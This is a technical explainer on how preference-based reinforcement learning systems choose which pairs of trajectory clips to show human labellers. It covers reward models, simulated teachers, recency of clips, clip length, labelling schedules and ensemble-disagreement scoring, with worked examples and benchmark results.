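# Choosing which trajectory segments to ask humans about in preference-based reinforcement learning

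## How an agent learns from comparisons, and why the choice of question matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more frequent. Someone has to write the rule that produces the reward, but for many tasks no one knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A written rule can also give high scores to the wrong behaviour, so that the score alone doesn't expose the failure. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard hand-written reward and got an agent that earned the maximum score while walking on one leg.

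Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the written rule with a person's judgements. The person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a neural network learns from many such answers what reward to assign. With 200 answers, Lee and colleagues got the same walker to use both legs. An agent in training produces far more behaviour than anyone could watch, and a person can answer only so many questions, so the system has to choose which clips to show.

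### The training loop

At each discrete time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation. For a robot arm, this might be the joint angles and the position of a door handle. The agent responds with an action, such as a set of motor commands. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, in practice a neural network. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment then gives the agent a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones slightly discounted.

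In the preference-based version, the environment returns no reward. A second network, the reward model, estimates how good an action was in a given state. It learns from a teacher, who may be a person or a program standing in for one. The teacher compares two trajectory segments, each a short run of consecutive states and actions that a person watches as a clip of one or two seconds. The pair is called a query, and the teacher's answer is called a label. Christiano and colleagues allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or the teacher cannot compare them. The system discards queries that the teacher cannot compare.

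Three processes then feed one another. The policy acts and learns from the predicted rewards, the system draws pairs of segments from the resulting behaviour and sends them to the teacher, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far. For example, in a run from *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), the agents took 500,000 steps. The first 10,000 passed without feedback, and then the teacher labelled 100 pairs every 20,000 steps, for ten rounds.

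Many of these systems store past experience in a replay buffer and train the policy on it repeatedly, which saves a great deal of simulation. But each stored reward was computed by the reward model as it was at the time, so it becomes outdated when the model changes. Lee and colleagues recompute every stored reward whenever the reward model changes, and they found large gains from doing so. They also let the agent explore before the first question, rewarding it only for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Without this step, the first clips would show mostly aimless movements, and a teacher could say little about which of two such clips is better. The clips come from the replay buffer, so its contents also affect which questions can be asked.

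### From answers to a reward function

To learn from comparisons, the reward model needs a link between rewards and choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $R_1$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of the first segment and $R_2$ for the same sum over the second. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is

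$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

If the summed rewards are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Chess uses the gap between two players' Elo ratings in the same way to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, sums of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The same formula underlies the reward models that developers use to train language models.

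Training adjusts the reward model to make the teacher's actual answers more probable. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$L = -\sum \big[\, y_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + y_2 \log P(2 \succ 1) \,\big],$$

where $(y_1, y_2)$ is (1, 0) if the teacher preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, a teacher who picks the first segment produces a loss of 0.31, and one who picks the second produces 1.31. The push on the predicted gap $R_1 - R_2$ is proportional to the prediction error, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Now suppose the sums had been 6 and 1. The model would already give the first segment a probability of 0.993, and the expected answer would change almost nothing. The teacher would have spent just as long on it.

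Christiano and colleagues allow for human error by assuming that the person answers at random 10 percent of the time. This lowers the prediction of 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95. Without this assumption, a single mistaken answer on an obvious pair would produce a very large loss.

The formula also assumes that a person adds up the quality of every moment in a clip with equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) doubt this in *Preference Transformer*, because people respond strongly to remarkable moments. Using the same human labels, they trained one reward model that weights all moments equally and another that learns how much weight to give each moment. On four maze tasks for a simulated ant, agents scored an average of 20 with the equal-weight model and 49 with the learned-weight model, compared with 59 when trained on the true reward. Part of the gain may come from the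 second model's access to earlier steps in the clip. With learned weights, the average score rose from 62 to 84 on locomotion tasks and from 73 to 75 on robot-arm tasks. Most work on query selection still uses the equally weighted sum.

These systems usually train several reward models, called a reward ensemble. Christiano et al. and Lee et al. both use three. The models learn from the same labels but start from different random weights, or each trains on its own resampled copy of the data, in which some labels appear more than once and others not at all. Their predictions are similar where labels are plentiful and differ more where labels are scarce. The average of their predictions serves as the policy's reward, and many selection rules use the spread to compute disagreement scores.

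### What labels cost, and how many questions there are

Christiano and colleagues had contractors provide the labels for most of their tasks, and the average answer took 3 to 5 seconds. They used 700 labels for each simulated robot, or 35 minutes to an hour of work at that pace, and 5,500 for each Atari game. They estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours and would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for the computing. Short clips helped them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier studies that asked about whole trajectories, in less than ten times the human time.

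Thirty-six dollars covers only one training run on one game, with labels from people who needed just a sentence or two of instruction. Kim and colleagues labelled their own clips because they judged that control tasks call for experts and that crowdsourced answers can be noisy. Metcalf and colleagues used a crowd but had 50 people judge every pair to get dependable answers, or about 100,000 judgements for each task.

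There are far more possible questions than a person can answer. A run of 500,000 steps, cut into clips of 50 steps, yields 10,000 segments. The number of distinct pairs among $N$ segments is $N(N-1)/2$, so 10,000 segments make about 50 million pairs. A budget of 700 labels covers one pair in 71,000. At four seconds per pair, a person working nonstop would need more than six years to label all 50 million. If clips can start at any step, not only at multiples of 50, the number of pairs rises to about 125 billion.

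The reward model does not need all of those answers, because it generalises from the pairs it has seen. However, the results from a given number of queries vary a lot. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) ran the PEBBLE algorithm on a simulated door-opening task. It opened the door in 20 percent of trials after 500 queries, 29 percent after 2,000, 86 percent after 5,000 and 93 percent after 10,000. Their own method, which changes how the system picks its queries, reached 52 percent after 500. Both figures at 500 queries varied by around 20 points either way between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A gain is not guaranteed either, and Christiano and colleagues found that their selection rule did worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random.

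### The benchmark tasks

Most experiments use three families of simulated tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) includes tasks in which a jointed body must stand, walk or run, such as the two-legged Walker, the four-legged Quadruped and the Cheetah. Researchers score an agent by its return under the suite's own reward function, often as a fraction of the return of an agent trained directly on that reward. Christiano and colleagues used eight similar robot tasks, built in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

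Meta-World consists of tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or a window, pressing a button, or sweeping an object into a hole. The usual score is the percentage of successful trials. Unlike walking, many of these tasks have stages, for example grasping a handle and then pulling it. They also need more labels than the DMControl tasks. The benchmark suite *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses budgets of 500 to 2,000 queries on the DMControl tasks and 10,000 to 20,000 on the Meta-World tasks.

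The third family is Atari games, where the agent sees screen images and the score supplies the true reward. Christiano and colleagues used seven of them and blacked out the score display so that the reward model could not read it. Later work on selection has relied more on the robot tasks, and *PAWS* (2026) still reports results on ten Meta-World tasks and four locomotion tasks. It randomizes the goals and starting positions in the Meta-World environments, so its success rates there are not directly comparable with those from the B-Pref suite.

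### Simulated teachers

Each of these tasks has a known reward function. Researchers hide it from the agent and use it to grade the finished agent and to build an artificial teacher, which adds up the true reward of each segment and prefers the higher total. This teacher answers instantly, whereas a person would need many hours. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared six selection rules on the Quadruped task, with ten runs per rule and 2,000 queries per run. A person would need about 130 hours of uninterrupted labelling to give those 120,000 answers, for one task and one type of teacher.

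A teacher that is always right makes a poor model of a person, so B-Pref also includes five flawed ones. All six come from a single formula, the Bradley-Terry probability with two additions:

$$P(1 \succ 2) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $H$ is the segment length, $\beta$ measures how reliably the teacher follows the reward, and $\gamma$ discounts the earlier steps of the segment. Each flawed teacher differs from the oracle in one way.

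| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$ | always prefers the higher total reward |
| Noisy | $\beta = 1$ | chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistaken | 10 percent error rate | reverses one answer in ten |
| Skipping | minimum reward | discards the query if even the better segment earns too little |
| Equal | minimum difference | declares a tie if the two totals are close |
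| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | gives most weight to the end of the clip |

When two segments have total rewards of 2 and 1, the oracle always picks the first, while the noisy teacher picks it 73 percent of the time. The myopic teacher discounts early steps more than its setting suggests, because in a 50-step segment the first step has less than 1 percent of the weight of the last. The thresholds for skipping and for ties are each a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a segment of the same length, so they rise as the agent improves. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "skipping" differently. In its experiments, the teacher skips pairs that look too similar, regardless of how good the segments are.

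Wrong answers harm learning much more than missing ones. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that existing algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal teachers but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. The mistaken teacher errs 10 percent of the time, and it is hard to say whether that rate is realistic. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a disagreement rate of around 25 percent between human labellers. If two labellers err independently about a common truth, that means each is wrong about 15 percent of the time.

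Studies comparing human labels with scripted ones have had mixed results. On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as efficient as oracle labels and equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where human labels did better. Kim and colleagues report that human and scripted answers often disagree, partly because a person can see that an ant in a maze is facing the right way, which the script cannot detect. They warn that scripted evaluation can mislead, and *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also advises against treating human and scripted answers as interchangeable.

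In the crowd study by Metcalf and colleagues, policies trained on crowd labels and on oracle labels performed almost identically up to the last round of feedback. After that round, the crowd-trained policies reached 61, 80 and 53 percent of the reference return on standing, walking and running, while the oracle-trained policies reached 96, 91 and 60 percent. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the gap to people struggling to tell clips apart late in training, when both look nearly right. An oracle can rank any two clips whose total rewards differ, however slightly. A selection rule that favors close comparisons could therefore perform better in simulation than it would with a person answering.

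### The steps of choosing a query

In each feedback round, the system first draws a pool of candidate pairs at random from stored behaviour; Christiano and colleagues draw ten times as many as they will show. It scores each pair by how much the answer should improve the reward model, for instance by how much the ensemble members' predictions differ. It then selects the highest-scoring pairs, and some methods also diversify the selection to avoid near-duplicate questions in a batch. Others filter the pool or adjust the scores to avoid pairs that a person could not answer, or to favour pairs in which both clips come from the same stage of the task. The teacher labels the chosen pairs, the reward model trains on the enlarged set, and the policy resumes training until the next round. Uniform selection, the baseline, skips the scoring and shows pairs drawn at random.

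## Drawing the candidate pairs: old or recent behaviour, clip length and timing

A scoring rule can only choose among the pairs it receives. If every clip in the pool shows a robot lying on its back, so will every pair the rule can choose. Before scoring starts, the designer decides which part of the agent's history the clips come from, how long they last and when in training the teacher sees them. In some experiments, the choice of which part of the history to use has mattered more than the scoring rule.

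### Old or recent behaviour

A replay buffer holds clips from the whole of training, including early and half-learned behaviour that the agent has since abandoned. Drawing candidates evenly from the buffer teaches the reward model about many kinds of behaviour, which Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue is the wrong goal. They note that elaborate selection rules often barely beat random choice, and attribute this to the rules picking pairs that improve the reward model in regions the agent no longer visits. They call this query-policy misalignment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also warns that labels are wasted on regions the current policy may never visit.

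In their first demonstration, Hu and colleagues used PEBBLE to train an agent to move a point across a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10), by at most one unit in each direction per step. The true reward was minus the distance to the goal. The teacher answered eight queries, one at a time, about five-step clips. The demonstration compared three ways of picking queries: at random from the stored behaviour, by ensemble disagreement, and at random from the latest trajectories only. Most of the clips picked by the first two methods were outside the region the policy was visiting at the time. The agent that asked about recent clips learned best. Its learned reward differed from the true one but penalised detours more strictly, which suited the task.

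The experiment with the dot used only eight questions, too few to prove much, so the paper repeats the measurement on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. For each queried clip, it computes how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the clip. This likelihood was low for PEBBLE's usual queries and much higher when the queries came from recent trajectories. Returns also rose, although nothing else in the algorithm had changed.

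Their full method, QPA (query-policy alignment), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

- Queries come at random from a small store of recent trajectories, ten for most tasks. There is no scoring and only one reward model.
- The policy's training data lean towards recent experience. The policy learns through a value function, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. PEBBLE trains this network on steps drawn evenly from the replay buffer, while QPA takes half of them from the recent store until the last label arrives. Hu and colleagues call this hybrid experience replay.
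- Each labelled pair of 50-step clips yields 20 pairs of shorter clips, 35 to 45 steps long, with the same label.

An episode in the locomotion tasks lasts about 1,000 steps, so ten trajectories cover about 10,000 steps, half the number between two feedback rounds for Walker. PEBBLE's query store has a listed size of 100. The contrast therefore seems to be between the last ten trajectories and the last hundred, rather than between recent behaviour and the complete history.

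A short error bound gives the intuition. Write $Q$ for the true expected future reward under the current policy and $\hat{Q}$ for the value network's estimate. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the reward model on the states and actions that the policy visits, $\alpha$ the average error from imperfect training of the value network on those same states and actions, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Then, averaged over what the policy visits,

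$$|Q - \hat{Q}| \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

If the learned reward is off by $\epsilon$ at every step, the discounted errors $\epsilon, \gamma\epsilon, \gamma^2\epsilon, \ldots$ add up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\epsilon$ with the usual $\gamma$ of 0.99. This sum bounds the error in the current policy's estimated value, and reward errors in states the policy never visits don't affect it. However, the bound gives no guarantee about actions the policy rarely takes, which the system must also judge to improve the policy.

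Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, both of which selected queries by disagreement. SURF extends PEBBLE by using the reward model's confident predictions on unlabelled pairs as extra labels and by also training on cropped clips. The table gives some of their results with an oracle teacher, as means and standard deviations over five runs. The last three rows are success rates in percent, and the others are returns.

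| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
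| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 |
| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 100 |

On Walker-walk, QPA with 60 labels did better than PEBBLE with 150. QPA's gains on the Quadruped are modest compared with the spread between runs. On the three robot-arm tasks, QPA leads PEBBLE by 5 to 7 points, but with standard deviations of up to 43, five runs are too few to tell which is better.

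The table also compares complete methods rather than individual components. When Hu and colleagues added QPA's components to PEBBLE one at a time, recent queries helped, but QPA's success came from combining them with hybrid replay. Shorter clips helped in most cases. In a cleaner test of where clips should come from, they kept the rest of QPA unchanged but drew 20 or 50 percent of the queries from the whole replay buffer, and performance on the locomotion tasks fell. Older clips could show good behaviour the agent has since lost, but Hu and colleagues point out that a random draw finds such clips only by luck. QPA also kept its advantage over PEBBLE on Cheetah-run with 100 labels from two people.

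Misalignment can't fully explain why careful selection disappoints. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh behaviour of the current policy. Hu and colleagues accept that such methods don't have the problem, because their queries come from that same behaviour. Yet the disagreement rule of Christiano and colleagues did worse than random choice on some tasks.

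### The price of staying close to the policy

A reward model that is accurate only near the current policy becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Each round of new labels corrects this, but once labelling stops, the policy keeps changing while the reward model stays fixed. On the Quadruped tasks, Hu and colleagues saw QPA learn faster at first than an agent trained on the true reward, then stall once feedback ended. In a further experiment, the teacher gave more labels and kept giving them throughout training. QPA then often learned faster than the true-reward agent, and on Quadruped-run it finished with a higher score. These results are consistent with the reward model going out of date, although the larger number of labels may explain part of the improvement.

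Hu and colleagues tried storing 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. The advantage on Quadruped-run disappeared with 50. If the store holds very few, the two clips in a pair tend to look alike, so the answer carries little information. Ten worked well for locomotion, but they used 30 for two of the robot-arm tasks and 60 for Door-open, so the store size has to be tuned for each task.

The more serious worry is that the agent may never try the best behaviour, so the teacher never sees a clip of it to prefer. Hu and colleagues reply that exploration should come from the policy, not the query rule. Their training algorithm, soft actor-critic, gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and QPA performed worse when they removed the bonus.

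In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) doubt that this is enough. They argue that a single agent pursuing the current reward model produces increasingly similar clips, and that QPA makes this worse by asking only about those clips. In one of their navigation tasks, the first four labels led the reward model to favour the upper-left region, although the highest reward was elsewhere. After 20 labels, the QPA agent was still stuck in the upper left.

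Their averages are less one-sided. In a two-dimensional navigation task, QPA scored -406 with four labels and PEBBLE scored -324 (closer to zero is better). With ten labels, QPA did better, at -112 against -165. In a maze, QPA and PEBBLE were about level with 8 labels, at 31 and 33, and QPA was slightly ahead with 20, at 111 against 98. These are means of five runs that varied widely, so they only suggest that recent clips are a poor choice for the first few labels and a better one later.

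PB² keeps the clips recent and varies them by training three agents at once. One agent maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for visiting states that let a classifier tell the agents apart, but only while their return stays within 90 percent of the first agent's. The teacher then compares clips from different agents. With four labels in the navigation task, PB² scored -211, well ahead of both other methods, though QPA had caught up by ten labels. On the DMControl tasks, PB² and QPA were about equal with a perfect teacher. Driss and colleagues then made the teacher answer at random whenever two returns differed by less than 10 percent. With this teacher, PB² reached about 750 on Walker-walk, against 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. This gap suggests that much of the benefit comes from clips that are easier to tell apart.

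Other methods treat recency as one consideration among several. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DUO as selecting pairs for informativeness, diversity and closeness to the current policy. According to Driss and colleagues, PPE mixes queries about familiar behaviour with queries about behaviour unlike anything the reward model has trained on. Luan and colleagues' STAIR uses temporal distance, a learned measure of how hard it is to get from one state to another. This measure also follows the current policy.

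*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks candidate pairs across the entire replay buffer, because a small random pool may not contain the most informative pair. The ranking favours clips with high predicted reward as well as high uncertainty. In an improving agent's buffer the high-reward clips are probably the recent ones, so in practice this may differ less from favouring recent clips than it seems. The agent also explores deliberately, using a learned model of the environment to simulate possible actions and preferring those it expects to yield either reward or new information. On most of the Meta-World tasks tested, it succeeded earlier than methods without such a model. But that comparison changes the exploration along with the query rule, so it doesn't settle whether old clips are worth asking about.

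For locomotion with a budget of about a hundred labels, the evidence favours recent clips. With only a handful of labels, or when the best behaviour is very different from anything the agent does early in training, the pool needs variety from another source.

### How long a clip should be

A label contains at most one bit of information, however long the clips are. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. A longer clip shows more of the agent's behaviour, so the label reflects more of it. But the label compares the clips as wholes, so the reward model has to infer which moments account for the preference.

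The choice between short and long clips depends on how much human time they take to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while just to understand the situation in short clips, while for longer clips the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a person needs two seconds to get their bearings plus the running time of the clip. A half-second clip then takes 2.5 seconds to judge and a two-second clip takes 4, so four times as much behaviour takes 1.6 times as long. A ten-second clip takes 12 seconds, three times as long as the two-second clip, and still produces one answer. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length at which the time had become proportional, and settled on 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari.

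Single frames worked worse than clips. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues saw large differences in performance and estimated that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to reach the same result. Lee and colleagues also found, using PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk, that the agent learned more from feedback on longer segments than on individual steps. Even clips of normal length can be too short for some tasks. With human labels, Christiano and colleagues' agent never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert, and they suspect that short clips of that game are confusing.

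The number of steps the reward model receives from a clip of a given duration depends on the simulator. In the robot tasks, a 1.5-second clip contained between 15 and 60 steps. Most DMControl experiments use 50 steps. For Meta-World, PEBBLE used 10 steps and B-Pref used 25. These settings are weak evidence of what length suits a person, because a scripted teacher labels a long clip as quickly as a short one. An experiment that counts labels instead of seconds will understate how much human time long clips take.

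### When to ask

The simplest schedule is to collect every label at the start of training, but it works badly. When Christiano and colleagues tried it, the agent moved on to states that the early clips had not covered, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The cause resembles query-policy misalignment, in that the labels describe behaviour the agent no longer produces.

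So the questions have to continue during training, but they needn't arrive at a steady rate. Christiano and colleagues asked more at the beginning, to have a usable reward model early, and fewer later, to keep it up to date. On the robot tasks a quarter of the labels, 175 out of 700, compared clips from an untrained policy. After that the labelling rate fell in proportion to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000},$$

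where $T$ is the number of time steps so far, so it had halved after two million. On Atari they collected 500 of the 5,500 labels at the start and let the rate decline more slowly. There the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, which stopped the old ones from outweighing the new.

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE with a constant, a decreasing and an increasing number of queries per round, keeping the total fixed. Compared with the constant schedule, the decreasing one doubled the size of the first round and the increasing one halved it. Over ten runs per schedule, neither improved much on the constant schedule in most environments, so a constant number of queries per round is a reasonable default.

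That test used the oracle teacher, which is equally reliable in every round, whereas people are not. Early clips can be too aimless to judge, and the crd that labelled for Metcalf and colleagues seemed to struggle with late ones. A schedule that put more questions in the middle might therefore help a human teacher but not an oracle. People also don't keep to schedules. Christiano and colleagues' contractors labelled at uneven rates, which may have concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game. The researchers give this as one reason why human labels did slightly worse than synthetic ones on Atari.

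### Making the first clips worth comparing

An untrained policy acts aimlessly, so its first clips aren't worth comparing under any schedule. One remedy is to start from human demonstrations of the task, but these are often hard to obtain. PEBBLE instead uses its label-free exploration phase, which Lee and colleagues call unsupervised pre-training.

To measure how new a state $s$ is, the system looks through the replay buffer, finds the $k$-th most similar state $s^{k}$ and pays the agent

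$$r = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert.$$

The reward for reaching a state is higher the farther that state is from its nearest neighbours among the states the agent has already seen. Maximising this reward approximately maximises the entropy of the visited states, meaning that the agent spreads its time over as many different states as it can. The phase lasts 10,000 steps, roughly ten episodes, and requires no feedback from the teacher.

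On Quadruped-walk with 1,400 queries, Lee and colleagues found that pre-training sped up learning and improved final performance, on top of the gain from recomputing the stored rewards. Pre-training also helped their version of the older method by Christiano and colleagues on the Quadruped and the Walker. That version discards old experience, so unlike PEBBLE, it could not reuse the exploratory steps to train its policy. Its gain must have come from a better starting policy, more informative first questions, or both.

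Pre-training is compatible with asking only about recent behaviour. Hu and colleagues pre-trained their agents for 9,000 steps, or about nine episodes, which all fit in a store of ten trajectories. If the first questions come right after pre-training, they draw on the full range of the exploration. As training goes on, the agent's attempts at the task replace that exploration in the store.

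## Scoring pairs by disagreement among reward models

Once the system has a pool of candidate pairs, it usually scores them by disagreement, which is how much the reward ensemble's predictions differ. This method, called query by committee, dates from 1992 and is not specific to reinforcement learning. The models all fit the existing labels about equally well, so when they disagree about a pair, those labels don't determine which clip the teacher prefers, and either answer will require at least one model to change.

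### The procedure, with three examples

Christiano and colleagues select queries in five steps:

1. Train three reward models on the labels collected so far.
2. Draw ten times as many random pairs as the teacher will see.
3. For each pair, compute each model's probability that the first clip is better, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. Compute the variance of the three probabilities.
5. Show the teacher the pairs with the highest variance, then retrain the models on the enlarged set of labels.

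Lee and colleagues also test this rule in PEBBLE, although by default they score pairs by entropy. Their Walker runs with a budget of 700 labels had 70 queries per round, so a tenfold pool would contain 700 pairs. Scoring them takes 210,000 reward predictions (700 pairs × 2 clips × 50 steps × 3 models), which is a small job for a graphics processor. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) points out that the search can also run for as long as time allows and return the best pair found so far. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, still uses a pool ten times the number of queries to test an entropy rule.

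Write $p_m$ for the probability from model $m$, $\bar{p}$ for the average over all $M$ models, and $D$ for the disagreement score. Then

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_m - \bar{p})^2.$$

Here are three made-up pairs with predictions from three models:

| Pair | Predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.107 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.0017 |

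For A, the deviations from the average are 0.4, 0 and -0.4, so the variance is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3, or 0.107. That is 64 times the variance of C, where the models differ only in confidence. B ranks last, although ranking by the entropy of the average would tie it with A.

Ranking B last makes sense if the clips are equally good and the models have learned this, because another label would add little. But the models may also predict 0.5 because none of them has learned anything about either clip, and the variance is zero in that case too.

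### Counting votes

A simpler version of the score ignores confidence and records only which clip each model gives the higher total reward, as 1 for the first clip and 0 for the second. If a fraction $p$ of the models rank the first clip higher, the variance of these values is $p(1-p)$, the form Shin and colleagues use. It is 0 when the models all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly.

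Counting votes discards how confident each model is. Predictions of (0.51, 0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.99, 0.01) both give a two-to-one vote with a variance of 0.222, although the variances of the probabilities are 0.00009 and 0.213. Voting suits larger ensembles, because with three models the only possible scores are 0 and 0.222, which separate contested pairs from uncontested ones but cannot rank the contested ones.

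Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, use 16 models. They treat each answer as a cut through the space of possible reward functions, which removes those that would have predicted the opposite answer. The 16 models are samples from what remains. If $n_+$ of the $M$ models prefer the first clip and $n_-$ prefer the second, the score is

$$\frac{4\,n_+\,n_-}{M^2},$$

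which is the vote variance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The system rejects any pair that scores 0.75 or less. A split of 12 to 4 scores exactly 0.75 and fails, while 11 to 5 scores 0.86 and passes. At least five of the 16 models must therefore dissent, and either answer contradicts nearly a third of the sample or more.

Xie and colleagues keep drawing pairs until ten pass this threshold, whereas Christiano and colleagues rank the pool and always take the top tenth, even if the models nearly agree on every pair in it. As the models converge, Xie and colleagues' search takes longer, which could be a sign that further questions would add little.

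Xie and colleagues compared thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, which require at least one, three and five dissenting models, on Walker-walk with error-free labels. They found that selecting for disagreement sped up learning. They also proved an upper bound on the number of queries. If every answer is correct and every query divides the remaining reward functions, the bound grows roughly with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent about doubles it. But the bound grows with the complexity of the reward model too, which is very high for a neural network, so it doesn't help much in setting a budget of a few hundred labels.

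Voting also works with more than two options. *AERO* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Each ensemble member votes for the best of several answers to a prompt, and the score is the entropy of the votes. With only two options, entropy ranks pairs in the same order as $p(1-p)$.

### Why disagreement favours close pairs

The variance depends on how much the models disagree about the rewards and on where the pair lies on the logistic curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If one model puts the reward gap between two clips at 0 and another puts it at 1, their predicted probabilities are 0.50 and 0.73. If they put the gap at 5 and 6, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.998. The models differ by one unit of reward in both cases, but their predictions are almost the same in the second.

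To make this precise, let $\Delta$ be the true gap in total reward and suppose that each model's estimate of the gap has an independent error $e$ with standard deviation $s$. Write $\sigma$ for the logistic function. For small errors,

$$\sigma(\Delta + e) \approx \sigma(\Delta) + \sigma'(\Delta)\, e,$$

where the slope is $\sigma'(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta)\,(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$. The first term is the same for all models, so only the second contributes to the variance:

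$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx s^2\, \sigma'(\Delta)^2.$$

With the same error $s$ throughout, the variance falls quickly as the gap widens:

| Gap | Predicted probability | Slope | Variance relative to a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

Equal noise thus gives about 31 times more variance at a gap of 0 than at a gap of 3. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan et al., 2024) proves a version of this result for models with independent, normally distributed errors. Its proof uses a rougher approximation, in which the variance is proportional to the slope rather than its square, so the ratio is only about 5.5 for small errors. The first-order ratio of 31 is more accurate in that case. The effect is much weaker with large errors, and a numerical calculation at a standard deviation of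 2 gives a ratio of about 3. Scoring by disagreement therefore favors close pairs most strongly when the models already largely agree about the rewards.

Both derivations assume that the models' estimates of the gap are equally spread out for every pair. In practice the estimates are more spread out for unfamiliar behaviour, and a pair with a gap of 3 can score the same as an evenly matched pair if the estimates of its gap are 5.5 times as spread out.

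Mu and colleagues also conclude that the selected clips will look alike. The proposition doesn't establish this, because it concerns only the clips' returns. A walker that lunges forward and then stumbles may earn the same return as one that walks steadily. The proposition also assumes that a model's errors on the two clips are independent, which can't hold for near-identical clips. The model makes the same error on both, so the errors cancel when one predicted return is subtracted from the other. The highest scores should therefore go to pairs with similar returns whose clips differ enough for the models to disagree about which is better.

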